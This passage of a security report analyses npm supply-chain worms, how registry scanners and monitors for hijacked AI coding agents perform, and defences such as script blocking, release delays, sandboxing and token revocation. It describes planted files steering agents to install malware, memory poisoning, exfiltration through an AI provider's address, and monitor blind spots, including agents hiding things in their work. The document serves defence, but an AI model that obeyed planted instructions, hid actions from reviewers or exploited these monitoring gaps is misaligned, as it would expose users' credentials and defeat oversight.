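Behaviour also changes, but more slowly. Later worms did not need the victim's AI tool to search for credentials, and CHAINDROP created public repositories only as a last resort. The signatures most likely to last are those based on steps the attacker cannot skip. A worm that spreads through packages has to publish infected releases, and the registry will list each one.

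## What behavioural monitoring detects and what it misses

Security companies have detected these attacks fastest by scanning new releases in the public registries, sometimes within minutes of publication. Victims' logs often recorded the same attacks, but the victims rarely noticed in time to prevent a theft.

### Registry scanning

A scanner downloads each new release and checks its code, or runs it in an isolated environment and records what it does. Researchers identified the malicious Tensorlake release about 11 minutes after publication, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). StepSecurity says it detected the infected SAP packages of April 2026 within minutes of the first malicious release.

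The Tensorlake malware ran during installation, so an alarm after 11 minutes came too late for anyone who had already installed the release. At its usual rate of about 12,000 downloads a week, the package would have been downloaded about 13 times by then. Amber-src, an imitation of the popular package ember-source, spread much faster in February 2026. npm removed it within five hours, but by then it had about 50,000 downloads, as DQ Channels' *Tenable flags npm supply chain attack* reports. If the downloads were evenly spread, about 1,800 would have come before an alarm at 11 minutes.

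The table compares the time to the first known alarm with the time until users stopped receiving the release. A dash means there is no reliable figure.

| Release | First known alarm | Time until removal or replacement |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Nx, August 2025 | Shortly after publication (a scanner); about two hours (a user) | Just over four hours for the main package |
| Cline, February 2026 | 14 minutes | About eight hours |
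| amber-src, February 2026 | — | Within five hours |
| SAP packages, April 2026 | "Within minutes", according to the vendor | — |
| TanStack, May 2026 | 20 to 30 minutes | — |
| Tensorlake, October 2026 | About 11 minutes | — |

Detection was sometimes faster than the response, as with the Cline release. An alarm protects the next user only if it also blocks installation. A company whose package manager checks a scanner's list can be protected immediately, while everyone else has to wait for the registry or the maintainer to act.

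Attackers can also publish faster than people can respond. In the AntV attack of May 2026, SafeDep counted 637 malicious versions published in 22 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (2026). An alarm 11 minutes after the first release would have come about halfway through. More than 2,500 GitHub repositories soon carried the malware's marker, which means many thefts had already succeeded. StepSecurity treats that figure as the minimum number of machines and pipelines that lost credentials, but the true number may be lower because one victim can account for several repositories. In the Nx attack, Wiz found 250 cases of leaked files but only 225 affected users.

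The detection times in the table come from attacks that someone caught quickly. They leave out long-running campaigns such as MALFEX, so they make scanning look better than it is. The MALFEX attackers had been publishing malicious npm packages since August 2023. In October 2026, *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reported eight packages with about 40,000 downloads between them.

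### Build pipelines

StepSecurity says several of its products detected the SAP packages, including Harden-Runner, which monitors build pipelines. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) credits the TanStack detection to StepSecurity's package scanner, which could react only once the infected releases were public.

A pipeline monitor could in principle have reacted hours earlier. The attacker's files sat in TanStack's cache for almost eight hours before a release used them, and Tensorlake's repository contained malicious files for about a day. An alarm in either period would have come before any user of the affected package lost a credential. No other kind of monitoring gives defenders as much time to act before the theft.

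However, the monitor would have to record the right activity. Akamai notes that TanStack's publishing workflow did not seem to be compromised, so a defender who checked only that workflow would have found nothing wrong. A log of what the job loaded from the cache, and which earlier job had put it there, could have exposed the link to a stranger's pull request.

A pipeline can also install someone else's infected package. The time advantage then disappears, because the malware can take the pipeline's secrets during the installation.

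### Developers' machines and company networks

Monitoring software on a developer's machine can sometimes stop an attack before credentials are stolen. Forever Security says its product blocked the malicious package that instructions in a planted file directed Codex to install. The Trigger.dev case is more typical. The laptop held useful evidence, but nobody looked at it until the attacker had begun to damage repositories.

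If the software only reports suspicious reads, the alert usually comes after the theft and mainly helps the company decide which credentials to revoke. Given Elastic's eight-minute average, the company may still revoke them too late.

Network monitoring has a weaker record. No company's network equipment raised the first known alarm in any of the attacks described above. Many of the attacks sent stolen data to GitHub, so the uploads blended in with normal traffic. Network logs are more useful for reconstructing an attack afterwards.

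### Account logs

The Nx attack leaked the secrets of more than 1,700 users. Wiz warned more than 50 major organisations that they were affected, and most had not known. Their logs often contained no trace of the upload.

Companies that had the relevant logs were not much faster at detecting the attacks. Trigger.dev noticed the attacker about 17 hours after the first burst of cloning, and the victim of UNC6426 noticed three days after the infection. In both cases the attackers already had the credentials by then.

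An alert after the theft can still prevent most of the damage. In the Nx case, the mass exposure of private repositories began more than 40 hours after the first malicious release, so a company that revoked its tokens on the first day would have avoided it. Wiz found that the attacker in this second wave connected through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Few employees reach their company's code through Tor, so an alert for Tor connections should produce few false alarms at most companies.

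### Tests of package detectors

*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports how often 11 detectors raised false alarms when tested on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular harmless packages from npm. Reports of single attacks do not show this rate.

GuardDog, an open-source tool that searches a package's code with fixed rules, caught about 90% of the malicious versions and, based on the published figures, flagged about 2.5% of the harmless packages. The test may have favoured GuardDog somewhat, because the researchers used it and one other tool to find suspicious code when checking which packages were malicious.

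When Packj ran each package and recorded its actions, it caught 95% of the malicious packages but also flagged 64% of the harmless ones. Guo and colleagues attribute these false alarms to a gap between capability and intent. A harmless build script and a credential stealer can both start programs and contact servers, so a tool that flags those actions flags both. Credential theft is especially hard to recognise because legitimate login libraries use the same functions.

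Combinations of actions are more revealing than single actions. One machine-learning tool detected 3.2% of packages that collected data without sending it out, but 79.3% of those that did both. This supports monitoring sequences of actions, although attackers can shorten them. By 2024 and 2025, about one malicious package in eight used only one or two sensitive functions, often to run a single shell command.

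The same tool's detection rate fell from 87% for malware published in 2021 to 39% for malware published in 2023. Guo and colleagues attribute the fall to malware becoming simpler and looking more like ordinary code, rather than to attackers becoming cleverer. GuardDog's results declined, then recovered because its developers updated its rules.

Releases published after a detector is built give a fairer test of whether it can catch unseen attacks. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) reports a 37-day test of this kind on PyPI, using a detector that reads code without running it. The final count included about 91,800 releases, of which 216 were known to be malicious. At a strict setting, the detector caught 92 of the malicious releases and raised 81 false alarms. At a looser setting, it caught 180 and raised 781 false alarms.

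In an earlier live test by the same researchers, the detection rate at the looser setting fell from about 95% on the prepared test data to 69% on PyPI. The strict setting suits PyPI's maintainers, who have about 20 minutes a week for such checks, but it misses more than half of the malicious releases. PyPI began its own scanning project in 2020 and abandoned it two years later because it produced too many false positives.

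*MalGuard* (2025) describes another live test on PyPI. The detector flagged 144 of 64,348 packages, and reviewers confirmed that 113 were malicious. Most of the 31 false alarms were users' test demos. Since the reviewers examined only the flagged packages, we don't know how many malicious ones the detector missed.

### Tests of monitors for AI agents

A monitor for AI agents checks sessions instead of packages, usually by looking at the sequence of tools the agent used. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of such monitors. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. Hijacked sessions are presumably far rarer in a company, so a much smaller share of alerts would be correct there than in these tests.

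The researchers then tested their own detectors on simulated agent sessions. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it scored a random attacked session higher than a random harmless one about 88% of the time. But it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of sessions contained attacks.

When fewer than about half of the tool calls involved tools the detectors had seen in training, some of the better detectors fell behind ones they had previously outperformed. A company could face the same problem after adding an MCP server. Every detector trained on the first benchmark did about as well as chance on a second one.

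AlignmentCheck, which Abbasi and colleagues did not train on either benchmark, did better. It uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the second benchmark. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, AlignmentCheck with an openly available model would still raise about nine false alerts for every true one.

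These benchmarks mostly cover tasks such as email and banking. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to coding tools in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They recorded 4,047 sessions of Anthropic's command-line agent, including some with tampered MCP servers and some with malicious instructions in files and web pages. For each session, they kept the agent's own record and a log of its system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system.

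Detectors that used both records generally did better than those that used only one, because each record revealed attacks that the other largely missed. The detectors also recognised kinds of attack they had not been trained on. But typical harmless and malicious sessions matched on the most useful system-call measures, and only the more extreme sessions differed.

King and colleagues ran every session in its own container, so they always knew which session a system call belonged to. They leave two settings to future work: agents inside code editors and agents that run directly on a shared machine. Many developers use their tools in these ways, so a monitor on an ordinary laptop would first have to separate the agent's activity from everything else.

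| Detector | Test data | Detection rate | Harmless items flagged | Were the attacks new to it? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GuardDog | 13,708 npm packages | 90% | 2.5% | Not necessarily; the malware was already known |
| Packj, running each package | The same packages | 95% | 64% | Not necessarily |
| Montaruli and colleagues, strict setting | About 91,800 PyPI releases | 43% | 0.1% | Yes |
| Montaruli and colleagues, looser setting | The same releases | 83% | 0.9% | Yes |
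| *MalGuard* | 64,348 PyPI packages | Unknown | 0.05% | Yes |
| Abbasi and colleagues' detector with an AUROC of 0.879 | Simulated agent sessions | About four times the share of harmless sessions flagged | About a quarter of the detection rate | Not in this test; no better than chance on a second benchmark |

Scanners for agent skills can produce many false alarms too. On 1,500 harmless skill files, *SkillGate* (2026) reports false positive rates of 50.4% and 17.4% for two rule-based scanners, against 1.13% for its own method. Adding a language model to one of those scanners lowered its rate to 0.73%, but only with the threshold that worked best on the test data, which a company could not know in advance.

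### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

Suppose an attacker hijacks one AI tool session in a million, and a detector catches 95% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. These figures are invented.

**False alarms per true alarm = (harmless sessions × false positive rate) ÷ (hijacked sessions × detection rate)**

In a million sessions, the detector raises about 1,000 false alarms and an average of 0.95 true ones, even though most people would call it excellent.

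A company with 1,000 developers who each start ten sessions a day would reach a million sessions in 100 working days. Its security team would receive about ten alarms a day, which may be manageable. But the team would typically dismiss about 1,000 false alarms before a real one arrived, and by then an analyst might well dismiss the real one too.

A higher detection rate would barely lower the ratio. If the detector caught every hijacked session, the ratio would fall only from about 1,050 to 1,000, whereas a tenfold cut in the false positive rate would reduce it to about 105.

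Registry scanners have a much easier task. In the live test by Montaruli and colleagues, about one release in 425 was malicious. That is more than 2,000 times the share in the example, so more than half of the alerts were correct at a false positive rate of about 0.1%. Many of those malicious releases were probably new packages that nobody relied on. The researchers also ran the detector, at a much looser setting, on 1,596 releases of packages that a large software company used. It raised 46 alarms in 37 days, all of them false because no attack reached those packages during the test.

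The ratio also depends on what counts as a true alarm. *ADR* (2026) describes a detector that a company uses every day to monitor AI agents. Analysts judged 34% of its alerts true, 17% true but not malicious, and 49% false. That is far better than one in 1,000, but the most common true alerts concerned exposed credentials, which are often a problem even without an attacker. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the detector finds hijacked sessions.

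### What a second signal adds

Suppose a second detector of equal quality checks the same million sessions, and the team investigates only when both raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, the chance that both flag a harmless session is 0.1% times 0.1%, or one in a million. The team can then expect about one false alarm and 0.9 true ones, so the ratio of false to true alarms falls from about 1,000 to one to about one to one. But the pair misses almost 10% of hijacked sessions, compared with 5% for one detector.

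Real detectors rarely make independent errors. If a developer asks an AI tool to release an application, the tool may read a cloud credential and then upload a large archive. This harmless task could trigger both a rule for credential reads and a rule for unusual uploads. If 10% of the sessions that wrongly trigger the first rule also trigger the second, alerting only when both fire would produce about 100 false alarms in a million sessions, instead of the one expected if the errors were independent.

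In the npm comparison, GuardDog and IntelGuard seem to make many of their errors on the same packages. Of the 7,288 harmless packages, GuardDog wrongly flagged about 179, and IntelGuard, which has a language model compare each package with reports on known malware, wrongly flagged 108. If their errors were independent, both tools would flag about three of the same harmless packages. The precision that Guo and colleagues report for the pair implies that both flagged about 29.

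The combination was still useful because it raised 29 false alarms instead of 108, but it caught only 86% of the malware, compared with 94% for IntelGuard alone. Two other detectors in the study used the same 140 features and missed almost the same packages, so combining them brought no benefit.

Signals are more likely to be independent if they come from different records. King and colleagues' results suggest that combining the agent's own record with system calls is better than applying two rules to the same session log. Even then, an unusual but legitimate task can look suspicious in both records.

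### What monitoring cannot see

A company cannot search logs that it does not receive, such as those of its developers' personal GitHub accounts. It can partly make up for this by searching public records of GitHub activity for the developers' usernames it has on file, but this will miss personal accounts that staff have not reported.

The AI tool's own session record has a similar gap. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that this record is evidence only as far as the agent cooperates, and that it does not show what the programs the agent started did. AgentSpy instead records system calls and network traffic from the agent and every program it runs. This operating-system log does not depend on what the agent reports, but it also needs protection from tampering.

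Monitoring may also end too early to detect delayed behaviour. A scanner that ran a SANDWORM_MODE package for a few minutes would have missed its delayed second stage. Scanning the code may find that stage before it runs, and logs kept for longer than the delay can link it to the installation afterwards.

The malicious code in indexed-btree, an npm package with millions of downloads, ran when a program used the package rather than from an install script, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026). A check limited to installations would have missed it, but a monitor that also covers running applications might have detected it.

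Some detectors must observe a number of events before they can judge a session. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tests one that starts scoring at the twentieth event. The benchmark's tasks took three to five tool calls each, so the researchers joined 20 to 30 tasks at a time into longer sessions. Even then, the detector was active for only 61% of events. A short hijacked session could end before such a detector starts. Rules that judge a single action, such as reading an SSH key, can cover the events before then.

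Other thefts are visible but finish too quickly for anyone to intervene. SANDWORM_MODE sent out cryptocurrency keys within seconds. The owner can then use the file and network logs to identify which keys to replace or which wallets to empty. To prevent the loss, a company needs a control that blocks the action instead of only reporting it.

### What monitoring sees but cannot interpret

A hijacked session can involve the same user, program and even actions as normal work, so even a complete log of a theft may contain nothing that identifies it as a theft.

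*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) measured false alarms from its detector, which looks for agents that recall stored information and then send a message, since an attacker could use those steps to steal data. The detector raised a false alarm in about 41% of 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models. An agent that looks up a deadline and emails it to the team takes the same steps as an agent stealing data, and only the recipient differs. The study's earlier false positive rate came from sessions in which an attack had failed, so it was a poor measure of false alarms in ordinary work.

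Recording the destination address and what the user had asked for would narrow this problem. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a monitor that links an agent's communication with its model to the resulting events on the machine. An analyst could use it to compare an upload with the request that led to it. But the destination helps less if the attacker's traffic goes to the AI provider's own address, as in Darktrace's laboratory test of November 2026. Darktrace had not seen this technique in real attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant*.

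Researchers can test for this weakness with pairs of activities that differ only in what the monitor is meant to detect. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) uses this method for a different task, finding AI agents that a company has not approved. Some of its harmless test programs ran the same scripts as an agent, with the same processes, connections and timing, but contacted a service that had no language model. A similar test for hijacked tools could run the same commands once for the user and once for an attacker.

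That study also produced an accidental attribution. An AI coding agent was running the experiment, and the detector attributed an MCP server from one of the tests to that agent. The attribution matched the log, since the chain of processes did lead back to the agent, but it was useless for the experiment.

Valid provenance is equally easy to misread. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that in August 2026 attackers published ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen, a tool that generates code for web applications, and that all ten had valid provenance. Defenders can learn more by also comparing a release with the previous one and checking who reviewed each change.

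Intent is the hardest thing to establish because logs do not record it. In the deployment that *ADR* describes, most of the true but non-malicious alerts came from the company's own security teams testing its defences, and their actions could match a real attack exactly. A calendar of planned tests would explain many of these alerts. For other work, the analyst may have to ask the developer, as Trigger.dev did to confirm that the read requests in its Amazon log were legitimate.

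## Measures that limit the damage without detecting the attack

To steal a credential, malware has to run, find a credential that works and send it out. A worm also has to publish infected releases. Defenders can block any of these steps without knowing that an attack is under way, but each measure restricts some legitimate work.

### Blocking install scripts

Since version 12, which came out in July 2026, npm runs a dependency's install script only if the project has approved it. Otherwise, npm skips the script, prints a warning and finishes the installation (Gooding, 2026, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*). A stricter setting for build pipelines stops the installation with an error instead. The malicious Nx releases and Shai-Hulud 2.0 started from install scripts, so this default would have kept them from running during installation.

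Npm 12 also blocks two less obvious ways for a package to run code during installation. If a package contained a file describing a component to compile, npm used to compile it automatically, and attackers used such files to run code without declaring an install script. Packages fetched from a Git repository could run code even when the user had switched install scripts off, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026).

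Blocking install scripts does not stop malware that waits until a program uses the package, as in indexed-btree. In September 2025, attackers phished the maintainer of the popular packages debug and chalk and added code that also needed no install script. It replaced cryptocurrency addresses in the browser. Datadog Security Labs puts the downloads at more than 2.5 million and the reported theft at $500.

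Blocking install scripts causes problems for packages that have to compile or download something, such as the image library sharp and the browser-testing tool Playwright. If npm skips a compilation, the installation appears to succeed, but the program fails later when it tries to load the missing component. The developer then has to approve the script. Gooding notes that npm's review command shows what each script would start, but not which files it would read or whether it would use the network.

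An AI tool trying to fix the resulting error might itself approve the script. Npm stores approvals in package.json, the file that lists a project's dependencies, and GitHub advises developers to save them in the repository. Someone who downloads a stranger's project therefore probably downloads the stranger's approvals too.

### Waiting before installing a new release

A release delay, often called a cooldown, makes a package manager ignore a new version until it has been public for a set time. William Woodruff argued for it in November 2025 after examining ten prominent attacks. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that in eight of them, the attacker had less than a week to reach victims. Woodruff estimated that a delay would reduce exposure by 80% to 90%. But all ten attacks had been discovered, so the estimate may not hold for attacks that are harder to detect.

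A one-day delay on installing new releases would have been long enough to avoid the malicious versions of Nx's main package, which npm removed after about four hours. The delay would have had to apply to the developer's whole account, because Nx Console fetched Nx even on machines where no project used it.

A short delay does little against long-running campaigns such as MALFEX. Security specialist John Strand, quoted by ReversingLabs, objects that waiting assumes the malicious activity will soon be obvious. He was discussing the attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools, in which the attacker spent years building trust before adding malicious code.

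The delay also depends on an accurate release date. Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating dependencies, uses the date of the underlying code change rather than the release date when delaying updates to GitHub Actions components. Nesbitt points out that a version prepared 100 days ago but released yesterday would pass a seven-day check. An unfamiliar registry, like those that AI tools accepted in Bagmar and Saraf's tests, could presumably report any date its owner chose.

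Developers also have to wait for useful fixes. Dependabot proposes security updates immediately, but a general exception for urgent releases would be risky, because a malicious maintainer could call a release urgent. Delays can also break routine updates. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes a pipeline that failed because pnpm, an alternative to npm, rejected a version of caniuse-lite as too recent. The project used this package only indirectly, and new versions appear almost every day.

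### Who finds the malware if everyone waits?

Paterson (2026) objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait before installing new releases rely on others to install the malware first and suffer the consequences. According to Brockmeier (2026) in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, Woodruff replied that people who wait rely mainly on security companies, which have a financial incentive to find malware quickly.

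The fast detections described earlier support Woodruff, because a scanner can find malware before anyone loses a credential. Paterson's objection is stronger for malware that stays inactive during a scan and activates only on a victim's machine. If everyone waited a week, that malware might be discovered a week later.

Waiting also protects other people from a worm, a benefit missing from both arguments. People who wait don't become infected, so the worm can't use their credentials to spread. In the earlier example with invented figures, an infected package available for four hours had a reproduction number of 2.9. If two thirds of the installs came from people who waited a day, that number would fall to just under 1, and the outbreak would tend to die out.

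Paterson would prefer the registry to hold every release in a queue before distributing it. The queue would also cover one-off installations that bypass a project's settings and give maintainers time to notice a release they had not made. Debian, a Linux distribution, already holds new packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing version. Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better, but thinks it would be hard to take instant publishing away from developers who are used to it.

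### Isolating AI tools and installations

Vyskočil and colleagues treat the AI agent itself as untrusted. Their open-source environment, Terok, lets it work without step-by-step approval but limits what it can reach:

- Each task runs in its own container, so commands cannot read the developer's home folder.
- A firewall blocks outgoing connections except those on a list, and asks the user about new ones.
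- A vault outside the container holds the real keys. When the agent contacts a service that needs one, a proxy inserts the key into the request, so the agent can use it without seeing it.
- The agent saves its work to a local copy of the repository. The user reviews the result and decides what to forward to the shared repository.

If a developer had installed a malicious Nx release inside such a container, the script would not have found the GitHub token or npm settings on the developer's machine. But Terok would not have protected a developer whose editor, running outside the container, fetched Nx through the Nx Console extension. The altered Claude Code extension also ran in the editor, so isolating only the agent's commands would not have stopped it.

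Malicious code can also leave the container in the agent's finished work. Vyskočil and colleagues admit that this work is difficult to review, especially if the agent tries to hide something. The firewall cannot block every outside connection either, because the agent has to reach its model provider. In Darktrace's laboratory test, a file left through such a connection.

Vyskočil and colleagues show that existing components can form a working environment that runs unmodified versions of Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. They report no attack tests, so their claims about which risks each safeguard covers are based on the design. They assume the container and the host machine are secure. Terok can use a small virtual machine for stronger isolation, but this option is still experimental. Passing pull requests and issues through the local repository is planned but not yet implemented.

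Developers have to set up each project, decide which connections to allow and review the results. Codex's sandbox takes less work and blocks network access by default. However, installing a package usually requires the network, so a user may lift that restriction for the command that runs malicious code.

### Narrow and short-lived credentials

Credentials with narrow permissions and short lifetimes limit what a thief can do and for how long. Npm has begun to restrict tokens that are exempt from two-factor authentication. According to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), these tokens can no longer create other tokens, add maintainers or change a package's trusted publishing settings. A thief therefore can't use one to gain longer-lasting access to the account.

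But the thief can still publish infected releases with it. GitHub plans to end direct publishing with these tokens around January 2027. Until then, the change would not stop a worm like the one of April 2026, which searched for this kind of token.

GitHub has also restricted what pipelines can do when a stranger triggers them. Since June 2026, these runs can read the shared cache but not change it, and GitHub's standard component for downloading a project's code blocks a stranger's code in the situations attackers most often exploit. GitHub also added this block to older versions of the component.

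Either change would probably have interrupted the TanStack attack, which ran a stranger's code and then altered the cache. Refusing to download a stranger's code would not have stopped the Nx attack, because the command was in the pull request's title. Short-lived credentials can still be misused while they are valid, as happened at TanStack when malware inside the release job used the pipeline's identity.

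Datadog Security Labs notes that companies often have many old credentials that are hard to find and replace without interrupting work. Trusted publishing removes one of them, but only for maintainers who use a supported pipeline service. In April 2026, npm added CircleCI to the supported services.

### Human approval of releases

With npm's staged publishing, a pipeline uploads a release to a queue, and a maintainer must approve it with a second factor before anyone can install it. InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available, Adding a Human Approval Step* (2026) explains that the upload itself needs no second factor, so automated builds keep working. If TanStack's pipeline had been allowed only to stage releases, the malware could have added packages to the queue but could not have published them.

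Approving releases with a second factor helps less when the maintainer expects the release. Tiledesk's maintainer unknowingly published infected versions himself, and he would probably have approved them too. Maintainers still have to check the package's contents, because the second factor confirms only who approved the release.

An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account may be able to approve a release. Npm now makes high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code, to give the real owner time to react. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) quotes a commenter who says he bought the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars. He argues that the 72-hour restriction would have made no difference in that case.

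After its compromise, the Nx team adopted the manual approval, trusted publishing and provenance checks described earlier. Strumpflohner says the team also reviewed how its engineers manage their tokens and published a security policy with a contact address, so that people can privately report flaws like the one someone had pointed out on X.

Nx now also requires approval before a pipeline runs for any outside contributor. This rule alone might not have stopped the original attack, because the vulnerable check used a trigger that bypasses such restrictions. But releases now need manual approval too, so a stolen pipeline credential is no longer enough to publish.

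The drawback is that someone has to be available for every release. Projects that publish automatically every night, as Cline did, would have to change their routine or publish those releases as a separate package with weaker protection.

### Defaults in late 2026

| Product | Default protection | What remains open |
| :- | :- | :- |
| npm 12 | Skips unapproved install scripts | No release delay until the user sets one |
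| npm registry | Restricts account changes with tokens exempt from two-factor authentication | These tokens can still publish; staged publishing is optional |
| pnpm 11 | Blocks unapproved install scripts; one-day release delay | Malware that goes unnoticed for longer than a day |
| Dependabot | Three-day delay, except for security updates | Packages that people install themselves |
| GitHub Actions | Read-only cache and safer code downloads for runs that strangers trigger | Flaws such as the one in Nx's title check |
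| VS Code | Two-hour delay for automatic extension updates | Manual updates, new installations and some trusted publishers |
| Claude Code | Auto mode, with a classifier | The sandbox is a separate setting |
| Codex (June 2026) | Sandbox without network access | Commands for which the user lifts the limits |

JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY* confirms that npm's own release delay is off by default. pnpm turned on its one-day delay by default in version 11, but the setting is lenient. In version 11.1.3, if pnpm selects a release that is too new, it can add the release to a list of exceptions and continue.

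VS Code's two-hour delay on automatic updates is short compared with the time the altered Claude Code extension was available. The same delay in Cursor would still have left about nine hours for automatic updates to install the altered copy.

These defaults also protect only people who have the new versions. In July 2026, npm's developers hoped to bring version 12 to two older release lines of Node.js, which includes npm, but they could not make that decision themselves. InfoQ notes that the moderate protections arrive automatically, but maintainers still have to choose the strongest ones, trusted and staged publishing.

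### When revoking a token deletes files

If these measures fail, the victim has to replace the stolen credentials quickly. Tokens left valid after the Nx attack are widely believed to have enabled the first Shai-Hulud wave. But some later variants cause further damage when victims revoke the stolen tokens.

Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* is a first-hand account of an infection with Mini Shai-Hulud. The malware runs a background program, or watcher, that deletes the developer's home folder once the stolen token stops working. Revoking the token immediately, which is the usual first step, would have triggered the deletion.

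The Tensorlake malware of October 2026 used a similar watcher, written for Windows. According to The Hacker News, it ran code supplied by the attacker when the GitHub token stopped working, probably to destroy data.

Hicks (2025), in *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft*, cites Aikido's finding that Shai-Hulud 2.0 tried to delete the user's files if it could not log in to GitHub or find usable tokens. A machine with no credentials to steal could therefore lose its files. Disconnecting a machine while this version is running might also trigger the deletion, if the malware treats a lost connection as a failed login. A recent backup on another system limits the damage in either case.

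### The order of response

For the keyv wave of August 2026, the SANS Internet Storm Center stresses that the order of the steps matters more than any single step:

1. Disconnect the machine from the network, but do not shut it down.
2. Copy the evidence, including the watcher's files, without running them. The watcher removes itself after about 24 hours, and one of its files helps establish how long the machine was exposed.
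3. Stop the watcher, then remove its start-up entries and the hooks in Claude Code and VS Code. Clear the package caches as well.
4. Replace the credentials, starting with the npm token to stop the worm from spreading. Continue with GitHub, cloud and pipeline credentials, and any other secrets stored in files.

SANS considers disconnection safe for this malware. The watcher can't check the token with GitHub while the machine is offline, but it could resume checking if someone reconnected the machine before removing the watcher.

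Other guidance differs on timing. OSV's *MAL-2026-3469* (2026), an advisory for one of the infected TanStack packages, tells victims to replace all secrets immediately from a different computer and warns that removing the package may not remove everything the attacker installed. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45321*, also about TanStack, says to isolate affected systems before revoking tokens. A victim can follow both by disconnecting the affected machine first and then working from another one.

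But copying a whole disk can take hours, and attackers may use a stolen credential within minutes. A company may have to choose between preserving one machine's files and protecting everything that machine's credentials give access to. A good backup makes the choice easier, because the company can restore deleted files but can't take back a copied key.

GitHub has made revocation faster. Since June 2026, large organisations that use its enterprise service have been able to revoke all of a user's credentials at once. GitHub also lets people who find leaked tokens submit them for revocation, and in March it extended this to more token types. Submissions help victims who don't know about a theft, but revoking a token could also set off the watcher on a machine that nobody has isolated.
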